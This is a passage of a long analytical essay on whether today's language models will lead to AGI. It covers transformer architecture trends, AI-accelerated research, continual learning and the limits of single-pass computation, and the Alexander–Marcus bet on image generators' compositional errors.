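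Two later changes are larger. The first is the mixture of experts. Every transformer layer has a step that processes each token separately, and in the original design this step uses all its weights on every token. A mixture of experts splits the step into many smaller networks, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model of December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, or about 6%, on any one token. This lets a company build a much larger model without a matching increase in the cost of running it.

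The other change affects attention itself. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Linear attention avoids this with a running summary S, a table of numbers whose size stays fixed. In the simplest version, the layer adds the product of each new token's value v and key k to the table, then reads the table with the token's query q:

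new S = old S + v × kᵀ

output = new S × q

The output is v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + …, with one term for every token so far. Each value counts in proportion to how well its key matches the query. Ordinary attention blends the values in much the same way, but first turns the scores into proportions. Linear attention uses a table of fixed size, which cannot keep every detail of a long text.

Many designers therefore mix the two. In Qwen3-Next, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, three of every four layers use a refined form of linear attention and the fourth uses ordinary attention. MiniMax, another Chinese company, used linear attention in seven of every eight layers of a model in early 2025, but returned to ordinary attention in another model later that year.

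Much else has stayed the same. These networks still pass one list of numbers per token through a stack of similar layers, and developers still train them by gradient descent, at first mainly to predict the next token. In terms of the four resemblances set out at the beginning, the broad family is unchanged, parts of the architecture have changed, and the training recipe has new stages in addition to the original one.

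Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much the changes to the networks mattered. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published open recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text, then trained small models on different combinations of the two and gave them fairly easy tests. The newer texts reduced the computation needed by a factor of twelve, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so the better recipes helped even without the better text.

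Research on architecture still mattered. Patel and Han think its main contribution was to make very large training runs possible by preventing the breakdowns and memory shortages that come with size. Models as small as theirs would not show that benefit. Such models may also exaggerate the benefit of carefully selected text, since a small network has little room for anything else. Even so, the published progress came from making the same kind of learner larger and training it on better data.

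The researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a wager on whether this continuity will last. Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like" model would still lead on most standard language tests on January 1, 2027. In April 2026, traders in a prediction market on the wager, Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, gave him a 64% chance of winning. One trader had stopped betting against him because research seemed to be moving from new architectures to reinforcement learning. The forecasting site Metaculus opened a similar question in 2024, and in November 2025 the nineteen people who answered it put the chance at 98%.

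The outcome of the wager could depend on what "Transformer-like" means. A network with linear attention in three-quarters of its layers might count as a transformer with more efficient parts, or as a network that has mostly replaced the transformer's main operation. Like standard attention, linear attention produces a weighted sum of values, which supports calling the network a transformer, but by that standard very few designs would count against Frankle. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the design of their leading models, so the direct evidence of continuity comes from open models that are some months behind.

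### A family tree and a waiting time

Even if another architecture replaces the transformer, the two might be closely related. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used the family tree described earlier to argue this in May 2026. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning, because that seems a reasonable way to imitate the brain's learning on a computer. Critics such as LeCun think the field went wrong later, with the transformer. If they are right, AGI would need a new idea about as important as the transformer or, at most, as deep learning.

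Alexander estimates how long such an idea might take using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Nine years have passed since the transformer and sixteen since modern deep learning, so he expects to wait another nine years for an advance like the transformer and another sixteen for one like deep learning. He gives a 25% chance that the first will come within three years and the same chance that the second will come within five.

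These figures follow from a simple assumption, that the present is a random moment in the interval between two breakthroughs. If a years have passed since the last one, the chance that the next is more than x years away is

a / (a + x)

The chance is one half when x equals a, which gives the nine and sixteen years. It is three-quarters when x is a third of a, so there is a one-in-four chance that the wait will be shorter than three years for the transformer, and the same chance that it will be shorter than a little over five years for deep learning.

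The calculation uses no information about AI except one date, and the result depends heavily on which date is chosen. If AGI needs only another advance like the reasoning models of 2024, the rule gives a 25% chance that it will arrive within about eight months. If it needs something as new as neural networks were in the 1950s, the chance reaches 25% only after more than twenty years. Alexander responds to the worry that the easy discoveries have already been made by arguing that the number of researchers has grown enough to compensate.

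He also assumes that one breakthrough is enough. If Benson-Tilsen is right that several ideas are missing, the chance of finding all of them within three to five years is well below 25%. The next advance as important as the transformer also need not be one that AGI requires. For example, it might make models much cheaper to run without changing how they learn.

The time until a breakthrough matters because an early one would probably leave more of the present systems in place. Alexander expects companies to stay with LLMs for as long as scaling works. If scaling stops working, he expects them to try alternatives researchers have already proposed, and to continue from the point LLMs had reached. They would have the same computers, text and engineers, and good reason to keep whatever still worked.

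The family tree is less helpful for predicting which features of today's systems would carry over to artificial general intelligence. A system that branched off after deep learning might not use attention or learn to predict text. The tree also leaves out successful work that didn't lead to today's chatbots, such as the game-playing programs that learned by playing against themselves. The brain is evidence that some neural network is enough for general intelligence, but not that one trained by gradient descent is, since nobody knows whether the brain learns in anything like that way.

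### Whether AI will design its own successor

LLMs might lead to AGI even if they never overcome their weaknesses. Demski pointed out that they would only have to become good enough at AI research to take over the search for fixes. They would then be a cause of AGI, but AGI would not have to resemble them, just as an aircraft designed on a computer does not have to work like one. If these LLMs found a new design before scaling reached AGI, premise 4 would be false.

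METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study of how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. On a combined index of test scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

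Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public scores also allow another explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were still too weak then to help much. Anthropic's progress showed no such jump until late 2025, so its speed-up might reflect the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed at the start. If nostalgebraist is right, the episode mainly shows how much a new training stage can add to an existing kind of network, which is also Demski's argument about ceilings.

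Whether AI help with research makes a radically different successor more likely depends on what kind of research AI speeds up most. Patel and Han report a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training data look like work that automated researchers could do by training a model on each version of the data and seeing which does best. Research of that kind improves the present method of building AI systems.

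Automated researchers could look for new architectures in the same way, as long as a small, cheap version of an idea shows whether it is good. An idea that works only in a very large network, or only after a system has learned from its own experience for a long time, would be expensive for anyone to test. If the missing algorithm works on an ordinary gaming graphics card, as Byrnes expects, thousands of AI agents running small experiments might find it. Pachocki thinks fundamental advances could conceivably arrive in an avalanche as soon as 2027, as they did in mathematics. He has advances in pretraining in mind, so even if AI made all of them, the resulting systems might still start out as predictors of text.

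## Whether a trained model can go on learning new concepts

People's brains change as they learn, while the weights of a deployed LLM normally stay fixed. If AGI has to master subjects absent from its training data, this could be its most important difference from present systems. Byrnes, who expects AGI to need a learning algorithm like the one he attributes to the cortex, argued this in detail in March 2026.

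### Imitating a learner

Byrnes starts with programs that clearly keep learning. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program, began with random weights and learned board games by playing against itself. One part of such a program picks the next move, and another permanently adjusts the weights to improve later moves. The longer the program runs, the better it plays, and it can find strategies that nobody showed it. Byrnes considers human learning to be of the same kind. He doubts that any system of notes could replace the twenty years of learning in which a 15-year-old becomes an expert.

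Byrnes then asks whether an LLM could acquire this ability by imitation. Suppose a deep Q network, an early game-playing program, learns the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. A transformer trains on the record of its moves until it can predict the next one, and then training stops. The transformer might play much as the deep Q network did in the record. But Byrnes claims it would not keep improving over another ten million moves and end up with strategies far better than any in the record.

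An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, so it would eventually find the teacher's own learning rule and run it. A transformer can only settle on the closest match among what a transformer with fixed weights can compute. To continue as the teacher would, it would have to reproduce, in its temporary internal activity, millions of changes to another network's weights, each depending on the ones before. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to get the result of a long learning process is to run that process, using code that changes the weights. Any further improvement then comes from that code, not from imitation.

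Byrnes accepts that a transformer can imitate a few steps of learning, so it might match what a group of human experts could work out in a minute, but not what they could work out in a century. He predicts that LLMs training only on their own output won't get useful new concepts into their weights, but he leaves open whether some other method could retrain an LLM on its own experience. He doesn't infer that LLMs are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence.

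One commenter objected that the problem has little to do with imitation. If a transformer with fixed weights can't carry out a long process of learning, it makes no difference whether imitation or reinforcement learning produced those weights. The argument is then about the architecture rather than the training method. This version matters more for current LLMs, because their training includes a great deal of reinforcement learning.

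### A model that has never met linear algebra

Byrnes often illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. The makers of an LLM remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from the training data. Then they put linear algebra textbooks into the model's context, the text it can take in at once. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't answer, or go on to extend the subject.

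Linear algebra is a good test because its concepts build on one another. A matrix is a table of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (1, 0) into (2, 1), which points in a new direction. It turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), which points the same way as before but is three times as long. That makes (1, 1) an eigenvector of the matrix and 3 its eigenvalue. To find every eigenvalue λ, a student subtracts λ from the numbers on the diagonal and works out when the determinant of the result is zero:

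(2 − λ)² − 1 = 0, so λ = 1 or λ = 3

A model could copy this recipe from a worked example and apply it to another matrix. Understanding why the recipe works would require knowing that a matrix with determinant zero turns some list other than (0, 0) into (0, 0). That fact makes sense only to someone who already knows how a matrix acts on a list. Extending the subject would require a firm enough grasp of all these ideas to invent another.

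In Byrnes's view, nearly every sentence of the textbook would link terms that mean nothing to the model, and the model would have to make sense of them in a single pass through its layers each time it wrote a token. A student might need months with the same books, but her brain would change as she read, so pages that baffled her at first would later become clear. Her notes would help her because of that change, and if she could send them back to her younger self, she would have to work through them like another textbook.

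### How much one pass can compute

A layer in a transformer can use what lower layers computed at earlier positions in the text, but not what higher layers computed there. A conclusion first computed in layer 7 at the twelfth word can't reach layer 4 at the seventy-second unless the model writes it into the text. One pass can therefore do a great many computations in parallel, but only a limited number that each depend on the one before.

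Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this limit. They estimate the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a model needs between one written token and the next. Adding eight numbers counts as three steps, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion weights, the chain has at most

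11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

steps, where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum of about 131,000 tokens, that makes 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps, so a longer textbook gives the model more to read but hardly any more steps in which to understand it. Most of the steps are routine arithmetic inside the layers, and nobody knows how many successive ideas they amount to. One commenter who found Byrnes's argument convincing spoke of about ten.

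Written reasoning creates a loop that removes the limit on the total number of steps. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can run through a million layers in sequence. However, *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that only the token goes back to the bottom layer. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each one carries at most 17 bits, whereas the top layer's output is a list of perhaps thousands of numbers. The model also stores much of its internal activity from earlier positions, but each stored result is available only to the layers above the one that produced it.

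Byrnes slightly overstates the case when he says that the model looks at the textbook "with fresh eyes" for every new token. If layer 40 has formed a usable representation of an eigenvector as the model read a chapter, layer 41 can use it at every later position without working it out again. But if understanding a concept takes more layers than the model has, the model has to put some of that understanding into written words and read them back.

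### Whether notes can do the work of new weights

The main reply to Byrnes is that a model could write explanations for itself. If its upper layers worked out that a matrix is a way of stretching and turning space, the model could write this down in plain words. On later passes, the lower layers might quickly turn those words into a good representation of the concept and store it, and this stored activity would serve the same purpose as updated weights. Byrnes answers that textbooks already contain such explanations, and that the model's notes would only add more text of the same kind. He doesn't think any text could explain eigenvectors within one pass to a model whose training included no linear algebra.

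In some networks, stored activity behaves very much like a set of weights. The linear attention described earlier keeps a running table S, to which it adds something for every token. According to Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, the open model Kimi-K3 uses a refinement called Gated DeltaNet. Leaving out its mechanism for forgetting, the update is

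new S = old S + β × (v − old S × k) × kᵀ

The part in brackets is the difference between the value v that the table should return for the key k and the value it returns now, and β sets the size of the correction. The update is exactly one step of gradient descent on the square of this difference, so the layer learns as it reads. But it learns only to connect keys with values, and fixed weights produce both. The table also starts afresh with each new text. So the line between fixed weights and changing activity is less sharp than it looks, but that doesn't show that such a network can form a new concept.

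A second reply is that reinforcement learning could train models to write notes they can use. Training would favour explanations that suit the model's own lower layers, and would reward trying another explanation when the first fails. The commenter who suggested this agreed that current LLMs would fail the linear algebra test. He also expected the process to be messy and inefficient, but pointed out that people took a long time to develop linear algebra too.

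The recent history of LLMs gives this reply some support. Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of a single pass in open models has grown only slowly, and that no model exceeds about 17,000 steps, though they count steps slightly differently from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Pachocki has said that the depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Deeper passes can therefore hardly explain most of the progress since GPT-4, and the limit on one pass has been less of an obstacle to hard thinking than one might expect from Byrnes's argument. But this is only indirect evidence about new concepts, because the models may have done most of that thinking with concepts already in their weights.

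The third reply is that AI research may not require learning such deep new concepts. Statistics, computer science and machine learning already have well-developed concepts, and an LLM learns them in pretraining. It might make years of progress with these without needing any as new as linear algebra once was. LLMs could then help to find a way to build AGI, as Demski suggested, without being AGI themselves.

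Another commenter asked what would change if the first layer could look back at the final layer's output from the previous token. Wang and colleagues built a network that does this. At each step it combines the top layer's output h with the list of numbers e that represents the new token:

next input = (A × h) ⊙ σ(B × e)

A and B are tables of weights, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so the token controls how much of each part of h gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation for each token. With this change, networks with a billion weights, trained on up to 400 billion tokens, roughly matched standard transformers trained on 1.5 times as much text, and they often used fewer words to reason.

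None of the main tests required the network to learn a new field. A sceptic could say that the weights of the lower layers would still contain nothing about eigenvectors. An optimist could answer that the weights only need to contain a way of learning, and that the concept itself can be represented in the network's activity. If so, a small change to the transformer might be enough for a trained model to go on learning new concepts.

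### The nearest thing to the thought experiment

Nobody had tried the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it. The closest attempt so far is *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), which trained language models on text from before 1931 and tested whether they could learn to program. Each model saw a few Python functions as examples and had 100 attempts at each problem. The researchers compared these vintage models with models of the same design trained on the modern web.

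The vintage models did far worse, although larger ones did slightly better than smaller ones. Every correct program was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a hint that the model understood inverse functions. They may be right, but a model with 100 attempts could also find such a small change by luck.

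This is weak evidence for Byrnes's prediction. The models received examples but no textbook to explain them, which would make the task very hard for a person too. The largest model had 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens, less than 3% of the text used to train Astra. Much of its training text came from poor scans. In a separate test, models learned only 30% as efficiently from raw scans as from copies typed by people, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The main model had also learned about the United Nations, so a small amount of later text had slipped into its training data.

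Other models of this kind are no larger. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several with between 340 million and 13 billion weights. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Old text is therefore unlikely to produce a model like Astra but with no mention of computers in its training data. Filtering a single subject out of modern data would allow a much larger model, but linear algebra is used in so much of physics, statistics and computing that a thorough filter would also remove much of those subjects.

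A test called CL-bench gives models new material to learn. Experts wrote 1,899 tasks based on 500 texts that contain knowledge missing from the models' training data, such as unfamiliar systems of rules. *CL-bench* (2026) reports that the best model at the time, GPT-5.1, solved only 23.7% of them. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve methods meant to help models learn from a text, and found that they did little better than putting the whole text in the context.

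Models failed most of the tasks even though these texts average only about 10,000 tokens, much less than a textbook. But GPT-5.1 is well behind the models of late 2026. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a newer model can work out some unfamiliar rules without any change to its weights. It has not been tested on learning a large body of interdependent concepts this way.

### Learning by changing the weights

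The obvious alternative is to keep training the model after its release. One danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new overwrites what the network knew before. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes this as an unsolved problem and mentions some evidence that larger LLMs may forget more. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites contrary research, particularly on large networks with a lot of pretraining. It adds that companies already train LLMs in several stages on very different data, which could not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the previous one. That is a good argument, but companies choose and mix the data for those stages carefully, and everyday use would supply much messier data.

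According to the essay, cumulative learning is a bigger weakness. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts will usually learn the next one faster, and may understand some of the earlier ones better as a result. LLMs don't yet do this reliably, even after training on a huge number of tasks.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating a model, using Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights. One test gave the model 500 examples of software tool use, then 500 of finance, then 500 of biology. GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions but does not change its weights, raised the finance score by almost 40% after the finance examples. Nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology examples. Only self-distillation, which changes the weights, finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

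In the original form of self-distillation, a model answers questions with worked demonstrations in its context, then trains to give each token the same probability without them. This stores in its weights an ability that previously depended on the demonstrations. The July study used a variant in which the model's previous version acts as the teacher, so training on a new subject also pulls the model back towards its old answers.

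That pull became a problem when the facts changed. The researchers tested the model on facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, 500 for each of three periods, and on facts that had stayed the same. With self-distillation, the model struggled to learn the changes, and its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, did best among the methods that change the weights. It raised the score on changed facts by an average of 0.016 without a comparable loss on the unchanged ones. GEPA, which doesn't change the weights, scored higher on the changed facts, but it reached only 0.24 and lost some of the unchanged ones.

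No method did well at everything, and the material was much easier to learn than a new branch of mathematics. The study used one small model with its written reasoning turned off, so larger models might behave differently. Still, the results suggest that update rules face a trade-off between keeping old skills and correcting old beliefs, whereas a person who learns that a country has a new president usually manages both.

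Self-distillation also bears on the disagreement about the linear algebra textbook. The student can learn only what the teacher can already do with the text in front of it. If the teacher can't use the textbook at all, training will pass on its errors. If it can use even the first chapter, training can put that chapter into the weights, and the model might then be able to use the second. Repeating this would be much like a person working through the book. Byrnes expects such a loop to fail, but nobody has tested it on a subject that the model had never encountered.

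Other methods turn documents into weight changes more directly. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a large table of weights W alone and adds the product of two thin tables to it:

new W = W + B × A

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. If B is 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows high, together they hold only 128,000. Researchers usually find those numbers by gradient descent. Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI presented in February 2026, instead trains a second network to read a document and produce the two tables at once. Byrnes likes the idea but doesn't count it as real continual learning. One reason for doubt is that such small tables can hold only a limited amount, although larger ones could hold more.

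The July study tested two related methods. Cartridges trains a small component to stand in for a long text, and in-place test-time training briefly adjusts some of the weights for each input and then resets them. Each method learned from about 528 Wikipedia articles per period, and neither made much difference. With Cartridges, the average score on changed facts ended 0.8 points lower than it started.

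The study's most realistic test had agents carry out chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Before training, Qwen3-8B never completed a chain of more than one step. After training on a stronger agent's successful attempts, it completed 40% of the three-step chains and 6.7% of the ten-step ones. This large improvement came from copying the stronger agent, which is the kind of learning Byrnes already accepts.

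### What AI companies have deployed

Published designs were still far from solving continual learning, though Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In January the publication Transformer described HOPE, a Google network with at most 1.3 billion weights. Some of its weights change quickly as new information arrives, and others change slowly to protect what the network already knows. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the design probably just made the model forget a little less. Google had not tested whether HOPE could pick up new skills in realistic settings.

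Astra's memory feature doesn't change its weights. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, has gone further by retraining its Composer model on real users' sessions, as often as every five hours. That is much closer to continual learning than releasing a new model every few months. But Composer is learning to get better at a job it can already do, which is easier than learning a subject from scratch.

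### Which resemblance would fail

If AGI does need weights that change during use, it could still closely resemble today's LLMs. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, separates three choices: when a system learns, where it keeps what it learns, and what drives the updates. A company could change only the first, for example by running gradient descent on an ordinary transformer every night, using whatever the model had encountered that day. The architecture would stay the same, but training would never end and much of the data would come from the model's own work.

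Designs like HOPE also change where a network stores what it learns, so the architecture would differ too. Sheffield and colleagues make a similar distinction when they measure depth. They count weight updates during a task as part of a model's reasoning, because these can carry unwritten results from one pass to the next, but they don't count training between tasks.

A new rule for updating the weights would depart further from current training methods, and would probably also produce different learned algorithms. But Byrnes himself expects real continual learning to come from a program that repeatedly adjusts weights, perhaps by gradient descent. If he is right, AGI would still be a type of large trained network.

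One commenter suggested that the learner may be the whole series of models a company releases, each trained partly on what happened to earlier ones. By that standard, LLMs already learn continually, in jumps a few months apart, and faster retraining would make the jumps smaller. Byrnes could still ask where the text explaining a truly new concept would come from, since people worked out and wrote down nearly every concept that LLMs have learned so far before the models learned it.

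## What image generators' mistakes showed

People who argue that today's neural networks lack something essential often start from something the networks fail to do. In 2022, critics made this argument from the mistakes of image generators, and their conclusion could later be tested on newer generators.

The mistakes concerned compositionality, the way a phrase's meaning depends on both its words and how grammar relates them. "An astronaut riding a horse" and "a horse riding an astronaut" use the same words for different scenes, and English speakers can picture both. Scott Alexander asked DALL-E 2, OpenAI's April 2022 image generator, for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right, all on a green table. The four colours can be matched to the four objects in 24 ways, without counting the different ways to arrange the objects. DALL-E 2 drew most of the right shapes and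 colours but often combined them wrongly.

In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) tried 14 deliberately hard prompts and got ten pictures for each. Five of the prompts produced at least one fully correct picture, but none produced ten. In *DALL-E 2 Fails to Reliably Capture Common Syntactic Processes*, Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) found similar trouble with eight features of grammar, including word order and negation.

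Google's Imagen, announced in May 2022, drew astronauts riding horses very well. But as Marcus reported in *Horse rides astronaut*, it failed in all four published attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut. Its defenders blamed the training pictures or suggested that Imagen knew horses don't ride people. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a Google scientist, got the right picture by asking for a horse riding "on shoulders of" an astronaut. Marcus pointed out that Imagen could therefore draw the scene, so the fault lay in the link between language and images. He thought the network was doing something closer to matching keywords than to working out meaning from grammar.

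The rewording is good evidence about the algorithm that Imagen had learned. Marcus also made the broader claim that it was wishful thinking to expect systems with this kind of architecture to respect a prompt's grammatical structure fully. They took in the prompt as a string of words and had no step that worked out its structure. This argument is less convincing, because a network can learn a structure that nobody built in, as the Othello network learned the board.

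### Why Alexander expected the errors to go away

In *My Bet*, Alexander took nine prompts that Marcus had shown GPT-2 getting wrong and tried them on a later version of GPT-3. By his count, it got between five and seven right. He expected a DALL-E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" to bring a similar improvement in pictures within a year or two.

Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that the general weakness mattered, not the particular prompts. His collaborator Ernest Davis noticed that Alexander had retested only prompts that the older model got wrong, so the test could not have revealed any on which the newer model did worse. Even a model whose answers varied at random would seem to improve on such a test.

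In a second essay that month, Alexander argued that if a network a thousand times smaller than the brain reasons badly, but better than one 100,000 times smaller, its mistakes are poor evidence that a brain-sized network would fail. GPT-3 had about 100 billion parameters and GPT-2 about a billion, while a very rough figure for the brain is 100 trillion. He was close to 50–50 on whether scaling alone would produce an ability to model the world. He gave a 90% chance that AGI would descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3, but only a 40% chance that it would need no further paradigm shift.

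### The bet

One of Alexander's readers, Vitor, thought the generators made these errors because they lacked an internal world model, and that fixing them might be as hard as building AGI. The two bet $100 in June 2022. According to Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the best generator available on June 1, 2025 would make ten pictures for each of five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one or more of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. The essayist Gwern would settle any disagreement.

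The table shows how four generators did. Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of AI output, judged the first two, and Alexander judged the last two. Gwern confirmed the final result.

| Prompt, in brief | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Imagen 3, December 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: a woman in a library, on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth | No | No | No | Yes |
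| Oil painting: a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art: a child rides a llama through a desert, and the llama's tail has a bell on it | Raters split | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: an astronaut in space holds a fox that has lipstick on | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pixel art: a farmer holds a red basketball in a cathedral | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Alexander first claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, where he credited Imagen with three of the five prompts, those with the cat, the llama and the basketball. Google did not let Imagen draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. Surge AI then asked ten raters to judge the pictures, and only the cat clearly passed. None of the raters thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. When raters had to guess the prompts from the pictures, nobody mentioned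 a cathedral or a bell on a tail. Alexander withdrew his claim.

In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) objected that five prompts were too few, that Alexander had tried several systems and emphasized the best result, and that ten attempts per prompt were too generous. The number of attempts matters a good deal, because a generator that gets a prompt right in one picture out of five has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of at least one success in ten. Marcus preferred a test called Winoground, in which a system has to match two pictures with two captions that contain the same words in a different order. The models its makers tested did little better than chance, while people scored about 90%. But Winoground was designed for systems that match pictures with captions, which is a different task from drawing.

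The ten-attempt rule also hid differences between prompts. Chen (2024) reports in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that DALL-E 3 succeeded in nine of ten pictures of the cat but only two of ten of the farmer. Midjourney, a rival generator, failed in all 50 pictures. By the end of 2024, Imagen 3 had arguably done well enough for Alexander to win the bet. He later credited it with three of the five prompts, and *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* credited it with four. GPT-4o then got all five right on the first try.

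In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He noted that the prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained their models on them. He also gave GPT-4o a new prompt with five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a bear with three heads, and it failed all four times. Alexander had also found a failure, on a prompt that combined a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline and a raven with a key. He compared the failure to a person trying to remember long instructions after hearing them once, though he admitted that he couldn't prove it.

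Both men could be right. Suppose a generator gets each detail of a prompt right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability rises from 0.7 to 0.95, the chance of getting five details right rises from 17% to 77%, and the chance of getting 20 right rises from almost nothing to 36%. So a generator can go from getting most short prompts wrong to getting most of them right, and still make errors on prompts that are long enough. A person drawing from instructions can avoid many such errors by checking the drawing against the instructions and correcting it.

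### What changed between DALL-E 2 and the winner

DALL-E 2 used a network called CLIP to turn the prompt into a list of numbers, and other networks used that list to make the picture by diffusion. CLIP had learned to match pictures with their captions. Word order seldom matters for that task, because the choice is rarely between "an astronaut riding a horse" and "a horse riding an astronaut". If CLIP's list left out who was riding whom, enlarging the networks that drew the picture would hardly have helped.

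OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025. *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes it as an autoregressive model built into ChatGPT, unlike DALL-E, which is a diffusion model. An autoregressive model makes a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it, much as an LLM writes text. Gabriel Goh, who led the work on image generation, speculated in The Verge that this helps the model attach the right properties to the right objects.

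Training also changed. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) describes training on images and text together, followed by "aggressive post-training". According to OpenAI, the resulting model could handle 10 to 20 objects, while other systems struggled with five to eight. One sample picture shows a whiteboard diagram of a transformer passing its output to a diffusion model, which produces the pixels. If the diagram reflects the real design, OpenAI added a language model's way of composing a scene and kept diffusion for the rendering.

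The winning model was therefore not just a larger DALL-E 2, so the bet does not show that scaling alone fixed the errors. It better supports another of Alexander's guesses from 2022, that a slightly better language model would solve most of them. Marcus seems to have been right that the link between language and images was weak, but wrong about how to fix it, since OpenAI has not reported adding any explicit grammatical structure. Vitor's view fared worst, because a system well short of AGI met the bet's terms.

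The new architecture may not have been necessary either. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3 were still diffusion models, yet DALL-E 3 got two prompts right and Imagen 3 got at least three. But their makers had changed more than the models' size, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from better data or better processing of prompts.

### What image generators still get wrong

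By 2026 the best-known test of composition, GenEval, had become too easy, and its automatic grader was unreliable. *EPIC* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures the grader had marked as failures and judged 190 of them correct. GenEval's successor, GenEval 2, has 800 harder prompts (*UniEvo-VL*, 2026). One sample prompt in *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) describes five suitcases under five spotted kangaroos, to the right of a green donut.

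T2I-CoReBench, another recent test, scores different parts of composition separately. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) gives these results out of 100:

| System | Several objects | Several attributes | Several relations | Written text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 (the GPT-4o generator) | 84.1 | 75.9 | 72.7 | 86.4 | 79.8 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 85.7 | 77.9 | 72.6 | 86.3 | 80.6 |
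| Qwen-Image (Alibaba), re-evaluated | 78.0 | 91.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 78.5 |
| Qwen-Image with a new way of using the text | 83.8 | 95.5 | 87.7 | 72.1 | 84.8 |

The first two systems did worst on relations, the same kind of problem as the horse and the astronaut. The last two rows come from a separate evaluation, so they can be compared only with each other. They show that changing how the text guides the picture can improve every part of composition, which again suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the link between text and image.

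Counting is another weak point, at least for open models. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reports GenEval scores of 0.98 for drawing two requested objects and 0.84 for giving objects the right attributes, but only 0.53 for drawing the right number. The benchmark's grader is unreliable, which may explain some of that gap.

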